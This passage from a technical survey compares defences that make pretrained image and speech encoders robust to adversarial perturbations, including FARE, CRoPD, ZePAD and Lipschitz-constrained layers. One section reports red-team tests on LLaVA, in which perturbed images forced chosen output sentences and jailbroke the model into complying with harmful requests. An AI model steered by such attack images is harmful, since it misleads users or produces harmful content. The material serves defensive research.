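4. Update both networks to reduce the sum of this error, a penalty that keeps both distributions close to the prior, and a penalty on the distance between the two distributions.

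The distance is the Wasserstein distance. Its square is the lowest average squared distance between paired samples, over all ways of pairing samples from one distribution with samples from the other. For these Gaussians it is ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖s − s′‖². The training penalty also includes the entropy H of the pairing, a measure of how random it is:

penalty = min over pairings of [ (γ/2) · average ‖z − z′‖² − H ]

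The coupling strength γ sets the weight on closeness relative to randomness. For two standard normal distributions, the best pairing has a correlation of 0.62 at γ = 1 and 0.99 at γ = 50, the largest value Cemgil and colleagues tried. If the standard deviations are the same for all images, the penalty is (γ/2)‖μ − μ′‖² plus a constant. A linear probe on this encoder takes μ as the representation, so the penalty acts directly on the displacement. This reduces D(x, ε)/ε. Cemgil and colleagues argue that it reduces the local Lipschitz constant, but that constant can exceed D(x, ε)/ε.

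Adding the perturbed images to the training set would change the distribution the VAE learns to generate. To avoid this, Cemgil and colleagues start from a probability model of pairs of images whose representations tend to be close, then integrate over every possible value of the second image. The second image's probabilities integrate to 1, so its reconstruction term disappears. Only the real image's reconstruction error still contains the decoder's weights, as in an ordinary VAE, so the decoder's gradient is unchanged for a given encoder. The final decoder can still differ because it has trained with a different encoder.

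### Robustness on rare and common attributes

To test the method, Cemgil and colleagues trained encoders on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They froze the encoders and trained ordinary linear probes for 17 of the labels. They then attacked the encoder and probe together using PGD with 100 steps, 10 restarts and a radius of 0.1, which is about 25 grey levels if it is an ℓ∞ budget. The table gives the results for the Smooth Encoder. The ordinary VAE had 0% accuracy under attack on every task. The "constant answer" column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer for each label, calculated from CelebA's label frequencies.

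| Attribute | Constant answer | VAE, clean | Smooth Encoder, clean | Smooth Encoder, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 98% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Moustache | 96% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Necklace | 88% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| Straight hair | 79% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Hat | 95% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 77.3% |
| Earrings | 81% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| Blond hair | 85% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 53.5% |
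| Necktie | 93% | 93.2% | 92.7% | 51.7% |
| Brown hair | 79% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 93% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Black hair | 76% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 31.4% |
| Fringe | 85% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 27.0% |
| No beard | 83% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 24.3% |
| Wavy hair | 68% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Smiling | 52% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 58% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 0.7% |
| Lipstick | 53% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 0.6% |

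The four most robust probes have almost the same clean accuracy as a constant answer, so they may hardly use the image at all. For example, only about 2% of the faces are bald, and a probe that nearly always answers "no" is hard to attack because most representations lie far from its boundary. The three probes that clearly learned something, for smiling, gender and lipstick, beat the constant answer by more than 20 points on clean images but had about 1% accuracy under attack. On all 17 tasks, the Smooth Encoder was less accurate under attack than a constant answer, which no attacker can change.

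The encoder did become smoother, however. The ordinary VAE's probes for rare attributes were just as close to constant, yet PGD changed every answer that had been correct. With the Smooth Encoder, PGD could no longer move most of those representations far enough to change the answer. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness, since eyeglasses are rarer than necklaces but the eyeglasses probe was much less robust. Overall, the Smooth Encoder reduced displacement, but not enough to protect a probe with narrow margins.

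Cemgil and colleagues also report that one perturbation that fooled the moustache probe on the Smooth Encoder added a visible beard to the face, while the perturbation against the ordinary VAE had no visible structure. They note that accuracy is typically much higher under weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts, so a stronger attack than theirs might lower the figures in the table further.

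On coloured handwritten digits, Cemgil and colleagues found that training with adversarial neighbours found by PGD improved robustness much more than training with random points within the same radius, which gave only a small improvement over the ordinary VAE. This is expected, since random perturbations mostly miss an encoder's most sensitive direction. Using more PGD steps in training also tended to increase robustness, up to 20 steps, the most they tested on this dataset.

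The search also takes most of the computation, and later work tried to reduce this. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) used the decoder instead of a search. They decode a representation into an image, re-encode it and penalise the distance between the two representations. The method can improve a trained VAE without the original training data, and they report that it makes downstream classifiers more robust. But it only controls the encoder on images that the decoder can generate, which may not include an attacker's images. In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues kept the search but based it on the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation and normally takes a single step. They applied it to autoencoders without random sampling, and matched the distribution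 of attacked representations to that of clean ones.

### Adversarial contrastive pretraining

Making contrastive learning adversarial takes only a small change. Besides the usual random crops and colour changes, training also computes a perturbation that raises the contrastive loss. Liu and colleagues, whose bound on the rise in a classifier's loss uses this adversarial contrastive loss, write it for one image as

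−log [ exp(s(x + δ, x)/τ) / Σ over other images x′ of exp(s(x, x′)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs.

Minseon Kim, Jihoon Tack and Sung Ju Hwang published an early version in 2020. Others adapted the idea to methods without a denominator of this kind, or trained on clean images first and added the adversarial stage afterwards. Liu and colleagues report that after such pretraining, an ordinary probe trained on clean images is much more robust than a classifier trained from scratch. But adversarial training is slow, because every step has to compute new attacks. They cite a case in which training a small network on CIFAR-10 took one hour normally and more than 20 hours adversarially. If training an encoder once took thousands of processors, this slowdown is a strong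 reason to repair the finished encoder instead.

### FARE and the original representation

CLIP is the obvious encoder to repair, because so many systems depend on it. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, answer questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a language model. CLIP can also classify images without a trained probe. Its text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's representation. The text vectors serve as the rows of W, so this classifier is a linear head.

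TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial ImageNet images with their correct labels. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two faults in this method. It trains only against the text vectors for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the representation for other classes. Its loss also depends only on the angles between image and text vectors, so the length of the representation can change arbitrarily. This doesn't affect a head that compares angles, but a language model that expects CLIP's original output may fail.

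Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. If g₀ is the original encoder and g the one in training, the loss for an image x is

FARE loss = max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖₂²

This single term covers both clean and perturbed images because the maximum includes δ = 0. If the loss is 1, the new representations of the clean image and all its perturbed versions lie within 1 of the old clean representation, so perturbing the image moves its new representation by at most 2. If the old representation was 2.5 from an existing probe's nearest boundary, the probe still gives every image within the budget the label it gave the clean image under the original encoder. In practice PGD only estimates the maximum, so this reasoning explains why the method works but doesn't certify its result.

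Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine between an image vector and a text vector changes by at most twice the distance the image vector moves, divided by the image vector's length. If an image vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, its cosine with any text vector changes by at most 0.1. This is why classification by text vectors still works after fine-tuning, provided the loss is small enough.

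They fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, with 10 PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. They trained separate encoders with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, labeled 2 and 4 in the table. The attacks were two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps each. Both attacks used gradients through the fine-tuned encoder and the head, so they targeted the whole defended classifier. The figures are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

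| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it was about seven points more accurate than TeCoA at the same training budget. Its lead under attack is smaller and less certain. In PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE-4 had 50.0% clean accuracy on it and 50.2% under both attacks, which suggests that it gives nearly every sample the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both average about 31% at 4/255. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA-4 was clearly more robust, with 44.3% against 33.3%, as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels.

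The case for FARE is strongest in systems with a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder in LLaVA. With the original CLIP, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to zero under attack at 4/255. With FARE-4 it fell from 68.3% to 30.5%, and with TeCoA-4 from 63.2% to 31.7%. On image captions, where higher scores are better, FARE-4 scored 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 for TeCoA-4.

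They also tried to force LLaVA to output six specific sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images each. With 10,000 attack steps at 4/255, they succeeded all 150 times against the original CLIP, three times against FARE-2 and never against FARE-4. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing some wrong answer, which is why FARE-4 could resist every attempt and still lose more than half its accuracy on questions.

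A separate jailbreak test used images optimised to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 requests when using the original CLIP and 23 when using FARE-4. It complied with 13 even without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks might reduce the benefit of FARE-4.

### Later versions of FARE

Later papers keep the worst-case search but change the target or the training data. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends robust fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder, which FARE does not protect. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) returns to VAEs. Its method searches for perturbations that raise the loss of a released VAE, then trains the VAE on them with an added loss that keeps clean representations near their original values.

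Several papers bring text back into the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes TeCoA's weakness on new datasets to overfitting and proposes guiding training with better text than class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) repeats CLIP's contrastive training on adversarially perturbed web images and their captions. A ViT-B/16 encoder trained on 100,000 such pairs averaged 56.1% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255. The same loss on ImageNet images with class names brought no improvement, so the varied web captions seem to matter more than the form of the loss.

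*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares several methods after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. FARE had the highest clean accuracy, but the paper's own method, which varies the text descriptions during training, was up to 17.5 points more robust on unseen datasets under 100-step PGD at 1/255. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, FARE was about as robust as the method that used text. The two comparisons differ in training data and budget, so neither gives a general ranking, but a strict anchor to the original representation protects clean accuracy in both.

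Gains inside language-model systems have been modest. Under attacks on LLaVA at 8/255, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improved on FARE by 1.8 points in average caption score and 1.4 points in question-answering accuracy. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts three networks from the same CLIP encoder and keeps their representations aligned during adversarial fine-tuning to combine the strengths of different robust encoders.

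Adversarial training on a much larger scale may improve robustness more than a better loss. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares FARE with encoders from AdvXL, a large-scale adversarial training project. In one test at 4/255, the system scored 40.9 with FARE-4 and 57.8 with AdvXL's version of CLIP, which also had a higher clean score (72.4 against 67.1). FARE uses little training compute, which seems to limit how robust it can be.

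There is also some direct evidence that these methods make encoders smoother. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) added random noise to images from 16 datasets and found that the outputs of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders changed much less than those of the original. Sensitivity to random noise is a weak guide to sensitivity in the worst direction, but the result is consistent with the encoders' robust accuracies.

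### A robust autoencoder in front of the encoder

Some users can't retrain the encoder because it is too large or they have no access to its weights. Liu and colleagues' method, CRoPD, leaves the encoder unchanged and places a small autoencoder in front of it. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each image, and the frozen encoder receives the reconstruction. They train the autoencoder on images from the new task to minimize the reconstruction error plus λ times the adversarial contrastive loss on its compressed vectors. They then train a linear layer on the frozen encoder's output.

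They prove that low reconstruction error alone does not guarantee robustness. An autoencoder can reproduce clean images exactly and perturbed images almost exactly, and still leave the classifier with a large loss under attack. This is because the remaining error is itself a small perturbation, and the frozen encoder that receives it is as sensitive as before. The contrastive loss is meant to remove the perturbation before reconstruction, but it does not limit how much the decoder and the frozen encoder can amplify what remains.

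The frozen encoder was a large vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that they took the defence into account, and they used all the weights to compute gradients through the autoencoder, the encoder and the linear layer. Liu and colleagues ran PGD with 10 and 20 steps on all five datasets below, and AutoAttack on three of them. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

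On CIFAR-10, CRoPD had 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 40.3% under 20-step PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. An image counts as robust only if no attack succeeds on it, so the lowest figure is the best estimate of robust accuracy. The table gives the lowest figure for each dataset, along with that of ARAE, an autoencoder trained adversarially to reduce reconstruction error alone.

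| Dataset | Clean, no autoencoder | Clean, CRoPD | Attacked, no autoencoder | Attacked, ARAE | Attacked, CRoPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 79.3% | 1.2% | 7.7% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 4.4% | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| ImageNette | 96.9% | 83.8% | 1.7% | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 67.2% | 65.8% | 7.1% | 16.6% | 18.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 30.3% | 43.3% | 95.2% |

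The autoencoder helps on every dataset, but the contrastive loss doesn't always. On CIFAR-100, CRoPD had 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 18.3% under AutoAttack, which is lower than ARAE's. The 95.2% accuracy on house numbers was measured only under PGD, so it might also fall under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 48.0% under 10-step PGD to 40.3% under 20-step PGD, and a longer attack would probably lower it further.

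### ZePAD and attacks on the public encoder

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, defend against an attacker who has downloaded the public encoder but doesn't know the task. Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that they fine-tune on adversarial images, using labels as well as a loss that keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones. They train the third from scratch on clean local data. They then freeze all three and give each its own three-layer classifier.

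The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions. If a classifier's highest class probability is m, its weight is proportional to m · exp(3(m − 0.5)), so a classifier with m = 0.9 counts about six times as much as one with m = 0.5. Lei and colleagues expect the clean-data encoder to be most confident on clean images and the fine-tuned encoders to be most confident on attacked ones.

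Most of the ZePAD tests use AdvEncoder, an attack that computes perturbations from a public encoder without knowing the downstream task. With a perturbation budget of 10/255 and ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.1% to 87.0% on house numbers. Clean accuracy on house numbers also rose, from 66.4% to 94.6%, probably in large part because ZePAD's third encoder had trained on house numbers and the baseline encoder had not.

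When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the public encoders on CIFAR-10 and added only new classifiers for house numbers, accuracy under attack was 59.5%. This is the fairer test of a defence that someone trains once and reuses. The accuracy is far above the undefended 13.1%, but well below the 87.0% that ZePAD reaches when it is trained on the task's own data.

These attacks were not adaptive. In Lei and colleagues' "white-box" setting, the attacker has both public encoders, but not the local encoder or the classifiers. They report no attack that follows gradients through the combined prediction. Such a test can be misleading, as Pulfer and colleagues' earlier result shows, because perturbations computed on public weights mostly failed against a fully fine-tuned copy. In ZePAD's own control experiment, on photographs of ten kinds of animal, accuracy under attack was 35.5% for the undefended encoder,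 59.4% with the three encoders but no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full defence. About 60% of the gain therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't targeted, and an adaptive attacker could target them all.

### Stabilising every layer of a speech encoder

FARE protects only the encoder's final output, but the speech classifiers that Mousavi and colleagues tested also use earlier layers, with weights learned for each task. The researchers therefore apply stability training to every layer. They divide each layer's displacement by its typical scale, then search for the perturbation that maximises a smooth approximation to the largest scaled displacement. The term that preserves clean representations also applies to every layer.

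Training penalises the worst layer, the one that moves most, because a weighted average of the layers can't move further than that layer if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A bound on the worst layer therefore holds for any such weights learned for a later task, while a bound on the last layer covers only a classifier that ignores all the others.

Each encoder was trained on 100 hours of unlabelled speech with 10-step PGD and then frozen, and the classifiers were trained only on clean recordings. For comparison, a version of FARE was trained on the same speech with the same budget. The table gives accuracy under attack for Wav2Vec2 Large, before the extra step that widens the classifier's margins. The last column gives results from Mousavi and colleagues, who trained the encoder and classifier together on adversarial recordings for each task.

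| Task | Ordinary encoder | FARE-style | Every layer | Adversarial training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 5.5% | 39.7% | 62.2% | 82.9% |
| Intent of a command | 2.7% | 36.8% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| Speaker identity | 0.5% | 16.0% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Emotion | 0.8% | 9.7% | 26.5% | 38.7% |

Stabilising every layer worked far better than stabilising only the last one, and results on two other speech encoders were similar. A control experiment supports the explanation. It kept the same loss for preserving clean outputs but penalised displacement only in the last layer, and the gain was about as small as with FARE. The resulting encoder had the steadiest last layer of those compared, but the largest displacements in most earlier layers. The emotion result needs the same caution as the rare attributes in CelebA, because a classifier that always gave the most common of the four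 emotions would be right at least 25% of the time.

The attacks in this study were adaptive and more varied than those against CRoPD or ZePAD. Mousavi and colleagues ran four, each with 50 steps and two restarts, and computed gradients through the encoder, the layer weights and the classifier. One raised the classification loss, one reduced the margin, one maximised the displacement of the weighted average, and one shaped the noise to be hard to hear. A recording counted as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. The displacement attack was among the weaker ones. After the margin step, keyword accuracy was 76.7% under the displacement attack and 68.4% under the margin attack, so testing the defence only against the kind of attack used in its training would have overstated its robustness.

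Full adversarial training for each task separately gives the most robust classifier. On one graphics card, it took 10.7 hours per task, while stabilising a shared encoder took 18.9 hours once and widening the margins took another 0.37 hours per task. The shared encoder therefore takes less time in total for two or more tasks.

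## Sensitivity penalties and Lipschitz-constrained layers

Adversarial training has to search for an attack at every step, and it controls the encoder only where that search succeeds. Another way to reduce displacement is to limit directly how much the encoder stretches distances. A sensitivity penalty adds a measure of stretch to the training loss, but the encoder will still stretch distances where this lowers the rest of the loss enough. Lipschitz-constrained layers cannot stretch distances beyond a fixed factor, whatever weights they learn, so a developer who builds the encoder from them knows an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant L before training starts.

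### Jacobian penalties

The most direct penalty is on the Jacobian J(x) at each training image. Its largest singular value is the steepest slope at x, but differentiating that value through a large network takes a lot of time and memory. Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida (2019) instead penalised the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries, which they estimated with random projections. This sum is at least the square of the steepest slope, so a small sum guarantees a small slope. To estimate it, they picked a random unit vector v in representation space and computed the gradient of v · g(x) with respect to x. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by the number of outputs, equals the sum on average. This estimate takes one backward pass instead of the 384 needed to compute the sum exactly for an encoder with 384 outputs.

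This penalty applies only to the slope at the training images. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in trained encoders, the slope predicts displacement only over a fraction of a grey level. Unless the penalty also makes the encoder's response more linear, a small slope at an image is weak evidence about displacement under a perturbation budget of several grey levels.

### Spectral penalties up to the representation

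Spectral penalties use only the weights. They lower an upper bound on L, the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values. In 2017, Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed penalising the sum of the squares of these singular values over all layers. If three layers each have a largest singular value of 2, the penalty is 12 and the bound on L is 8. Reducing each value to 1.5 lowers the penalty to 6.75 and the bound to about 3.4.

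Power iteration finds the largest singular value of a matrix W with little computation. It multiplies a random vector by W and then by W's transpose, rescales the result and repeats, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. Because the weights change little from one training step to the next, a single iteration every few steps is enough.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, argue that the penalty should exclude the last layer, because the developer of a frozen encoder discards that layer after pretraining and each user trains a new one. If the penalty covers every layer, training can reduce it by shrinking the layer that will be discarded. They observed this in a small network trained on four points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. Penalizing all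 layers mainly shrank the last layer and failed to control the encoder's weights. When they excluded the last layer, the encoder's weights shrank and the last layer's grew.

In this network, the last layer grew and the decision boundaries moved further from the four points, so the penalty did more than rescale the representation. Growth in the last layer alone could have come from rescaling, which would not affect robustness.

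On real images, the size of the benefit varied. Yang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, froze its encoder and fitted a new logistic regression. The penalty made this classifier more robust without reducing its accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, the gain was small and came mostly from images that had been close to a decision boundary. The gain was much larger for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then gently fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but changing the predictions of those pretrained with the penalty took considerably larger perturbations. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually made the models less robust.

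These measurements come from the Tangent Attack, a black-box method that starts from a misclassified noisy image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It finds a perturbation that changes the label, but not necessarily the smallest one, so it can overstate robustness. A white-box PGD test would provide stronger evidence. Residual networks usually contain batch normalisation, and Liang and Huang found that its scaling can undo a reduction in the other weights. This may be one reason the gains for ResNet-18 were modest.

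### A hinge penalty on noisy neighbours

Khan and colleagues penalise stretch between actual pairs of inputs. For each training image x, they draw one neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, and use the loss

Σ max( 0, ‖g(x) − g(y)‖₂² − L² · ‖x − y‖₂² )

Here L is the largest stretch allowed. A pair within this limit adds nothing to the loss, which is why the loss is called a hinge loss. The total training loss is the classification loss plus the sum multiplied by a weight λ. The method needs only one extra forward pass per batch, whereas PGD needs several forward and backward passes.

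For handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 784 pixels, so nearly every neighbour was about 2.8 away from its image. With L = 0.032, the value used for all datasets, the representation could move by about 0.09 without a penalty. The loss therefore controls the average slope over a fairly long distance, but only in random directions.

They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, whose images they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. The encoders were small, with two or three convolutional layers and 16 or 64 outputs. They trained each encoder together with a linear layer, once with the hinge loss and once without, and then froze it. On each frozen encoder, they compared three heads:

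- the linear layer from the encoder's own training
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which they fitted to the frozen representations to obtain wide margins
- a prototype classifier called GLVQ, with one prototype per class

The prototypes start as training images and remain images, so a person can look at them. The encoder turns each one into a vector. With one prototype per class, this head is also a linear probe, because the squared distance from a representation z to a prototype's vector p is ‖z‖² − 2p · z + ‖p‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest score p · z − ‖p‖²/2. The three heads therefore differ only in where they place their boundaries.

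On MNIST, the combination of hinge loss and prototypes kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 (51 grey levels), while all three heads on the ordinary encoder fell to nearly zero. Under the fast gradient sign method, a weaker one-step attack, it kept about 81% at the same budget and 43% at 0.40. Khan and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. The average change it needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two.

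The gains on photographs were much smaller. With prototypes on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of 0.194 with or without the hinge loss. On Imagenette, the figure rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between training runs. The hinge loss combined with prototypes was still the most robust of the six models on CIFAR-10 under PGD. On Imagenette, the SVM on the constrained encoder was the most robust under PGD while accuracy remained substantial.

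It isn't clear whether the hinge loss helped the linear layer and the SVM on photographs, because Khan and colleagues give conflicting accounts. In their results, they report that both clearly beat their unconstrained counterparts on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at small perturbation budgets, but that the advantage shrank as the budget grew. In their discussion, they write that only MNIST improved, with no gain on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse results on Imagenette under stronger attacks. The safest reading is that any gain on photographs was limited to small perturbations.

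This is a problem for Khan and colleagues' explanation, which treats the SVM and the prototype head alike because both seek wide margins. They acknowledge the discrepancy but do not explain it. The choice of head may have mattered more than the hinge loss, since prototypes on the ordinary encoder were already more robust than the other two heads under the one-step attack on all three datasets. The comparison between heads is inexact, though, because PGD used a different loss for the prototype head and only one random start.

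### Why the hinge loss certifies nothing

The trained encoders did not satisfy the constraint even on the sampled pairs. The table shows how often a pair exceeded the limit of 0.032 and how much the encoder stretched the pairs on average, for three values of the weight λ. The main experiments used λ = 10.

| Dataset | λ | Pairs above the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
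| MNIST | 1 | 86.7% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4.1% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

A heavier penalty enforces the limit more strictly but loses most of the accuracy on Imagenette. Even with no violations, the Lipschitz constant could be much larger than the average stretch, because it is the maximum stretch. For a linear map on 784 pixels, the stretch in the worst direction can be up to √784, or 28, times the typical stretch in a random direction. An average of 0.028 on MNIST could therefore mean a worst-case stretch of almost 0.8. Dividing a margin by the target of 0.032 could overstate the certified radius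 by a factor of more than 20.

Reducing L also stops helping eventually, because the margins shrink along with the distances between representations. Khan and colleagues found that training went almost the same way with L = 0 as with L = 0.032. At L = 0, the loss penalises any movement, and only the classification loss keeps the representations of different classes apart. With L above about 0.7, the hinge loss had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the sampled pairs within that limit.

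They also warn other researchers about a mistake they made in preliminary experiments with L = 1, where they let the attack maximise the hinge loss together with the classification loss. This made the attack less effective at changing the label, so the classifiers looked much more robust than they were. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, a shorter paper by Khalid and Paaßen from April 2026, also used L = 1 and tested only the one-step attack, so the later results are better evidence.

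### Layers with a constant of 1

An encoder can be built so that its Lipschitz constant L is guaranteed to meet the target after training. Since L is at most the product of the layers' constants, L ≤ 1 if no layer has a constant above 1. ReLU always meets this condition, and a linear layer meets it if its largest singular value is at most 1. A residual connection, which adds a block's output h(x) to its input x, can double distances even if h has a constant of 1. Replacing the sum with a weighted average, (1 − a)x + a · h(x) with a between 0 and 1, keeps the constant at or below 1.

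When an encoder has L ≤ 1, the margin of a linear probe is a certified radius. Anyone who trains a new probe on such an encoder can certify each image with one forward pass, without running an attack or analyzing the encoder further.

A Lipschitz limit of 1 does not restrict which labels a classifier can give, because dividing all the scores of any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant by that constant leaves every label unchanged. The division also shrinks the score gaps, so training has to produce wide margins within the limit. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the image a score gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 closed it. A classifier with a constant of 1 had a much smaller gap, yet that gap certified a radius of 0.24. Training for certified accuracy therefore usually uses a loss that penalizes score gaps below √2 times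 the desired radius.

### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators. The division scales all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor, so 10 and 1 become 1 and 0.1. If the difference between two images lies along the direction with the smaller value in each of five layers, it shrinks by a factor of 100,000. The bound on L is still 1, but their representations are now almost identical, and a probe can't separate them with a useful margin.

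Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and then

‖Wx − Wx′‖₂² = (x − x′)ᵀ WᵀW (x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂²

The layer preserves every distance, so all its singular values are 1. This also makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a less pessimistic bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the layer stretches every direction by the same factor.

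Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, again use a penalty to obtain such layers, this time on the squared size of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues point out that with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty is the same as a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Running the algorithm to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so in practice the matrices are only nearly orthogonal and the limit is not strict.

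A second method lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and computes an orthogonal W from it. The Cayley transform, for example, uses

A = θ − θᵀ,  W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

and W is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2 · arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn. After training, one can compute W once and store it, and the layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one. Convolutions are harder to constrain, because the condition applies to the effect of a small kernel on a whole image. Several methods take a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and make each of these matrices orthogonal. This adds the cost of the transform whenever the network runs.

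Activation functions can also waste margin. ReLU, for example, erases any difference between two negative numbers. ReLU networks whose layers have this kind of limit cannot represent a function with slope 1 or −1 everywhere, such as |x|, if they must also preserve the slope. Anil and colleagues therefore proposed GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length and the size of the gradient. Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with one output can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant under the ℓ∞ norm. According to Brau and colleagues, a later proof covers ReLU networks with residual connections, again for one output. It is unknown whether the result holds for several outputs, as in an encoder.

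### When the computed constant is too small

These certificates depend on accurate estimates of each layer's largest singular value. Power iteration approaches this value from below, so stopping early underestimates it. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 0.9 times the true value, the normalised network's layer constants multiply to about 2.9 instead of 1, and the claimed radius could be nearly three times too large. Gram iteration, a related method, approaches the value from above, so stopping early does not inflate the radius.

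Brau and colleagues report that researchers led by Tobler checked the program Leino and colleagues had released with their certified networks, and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the program had left uncertified. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

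### The largest certified networks

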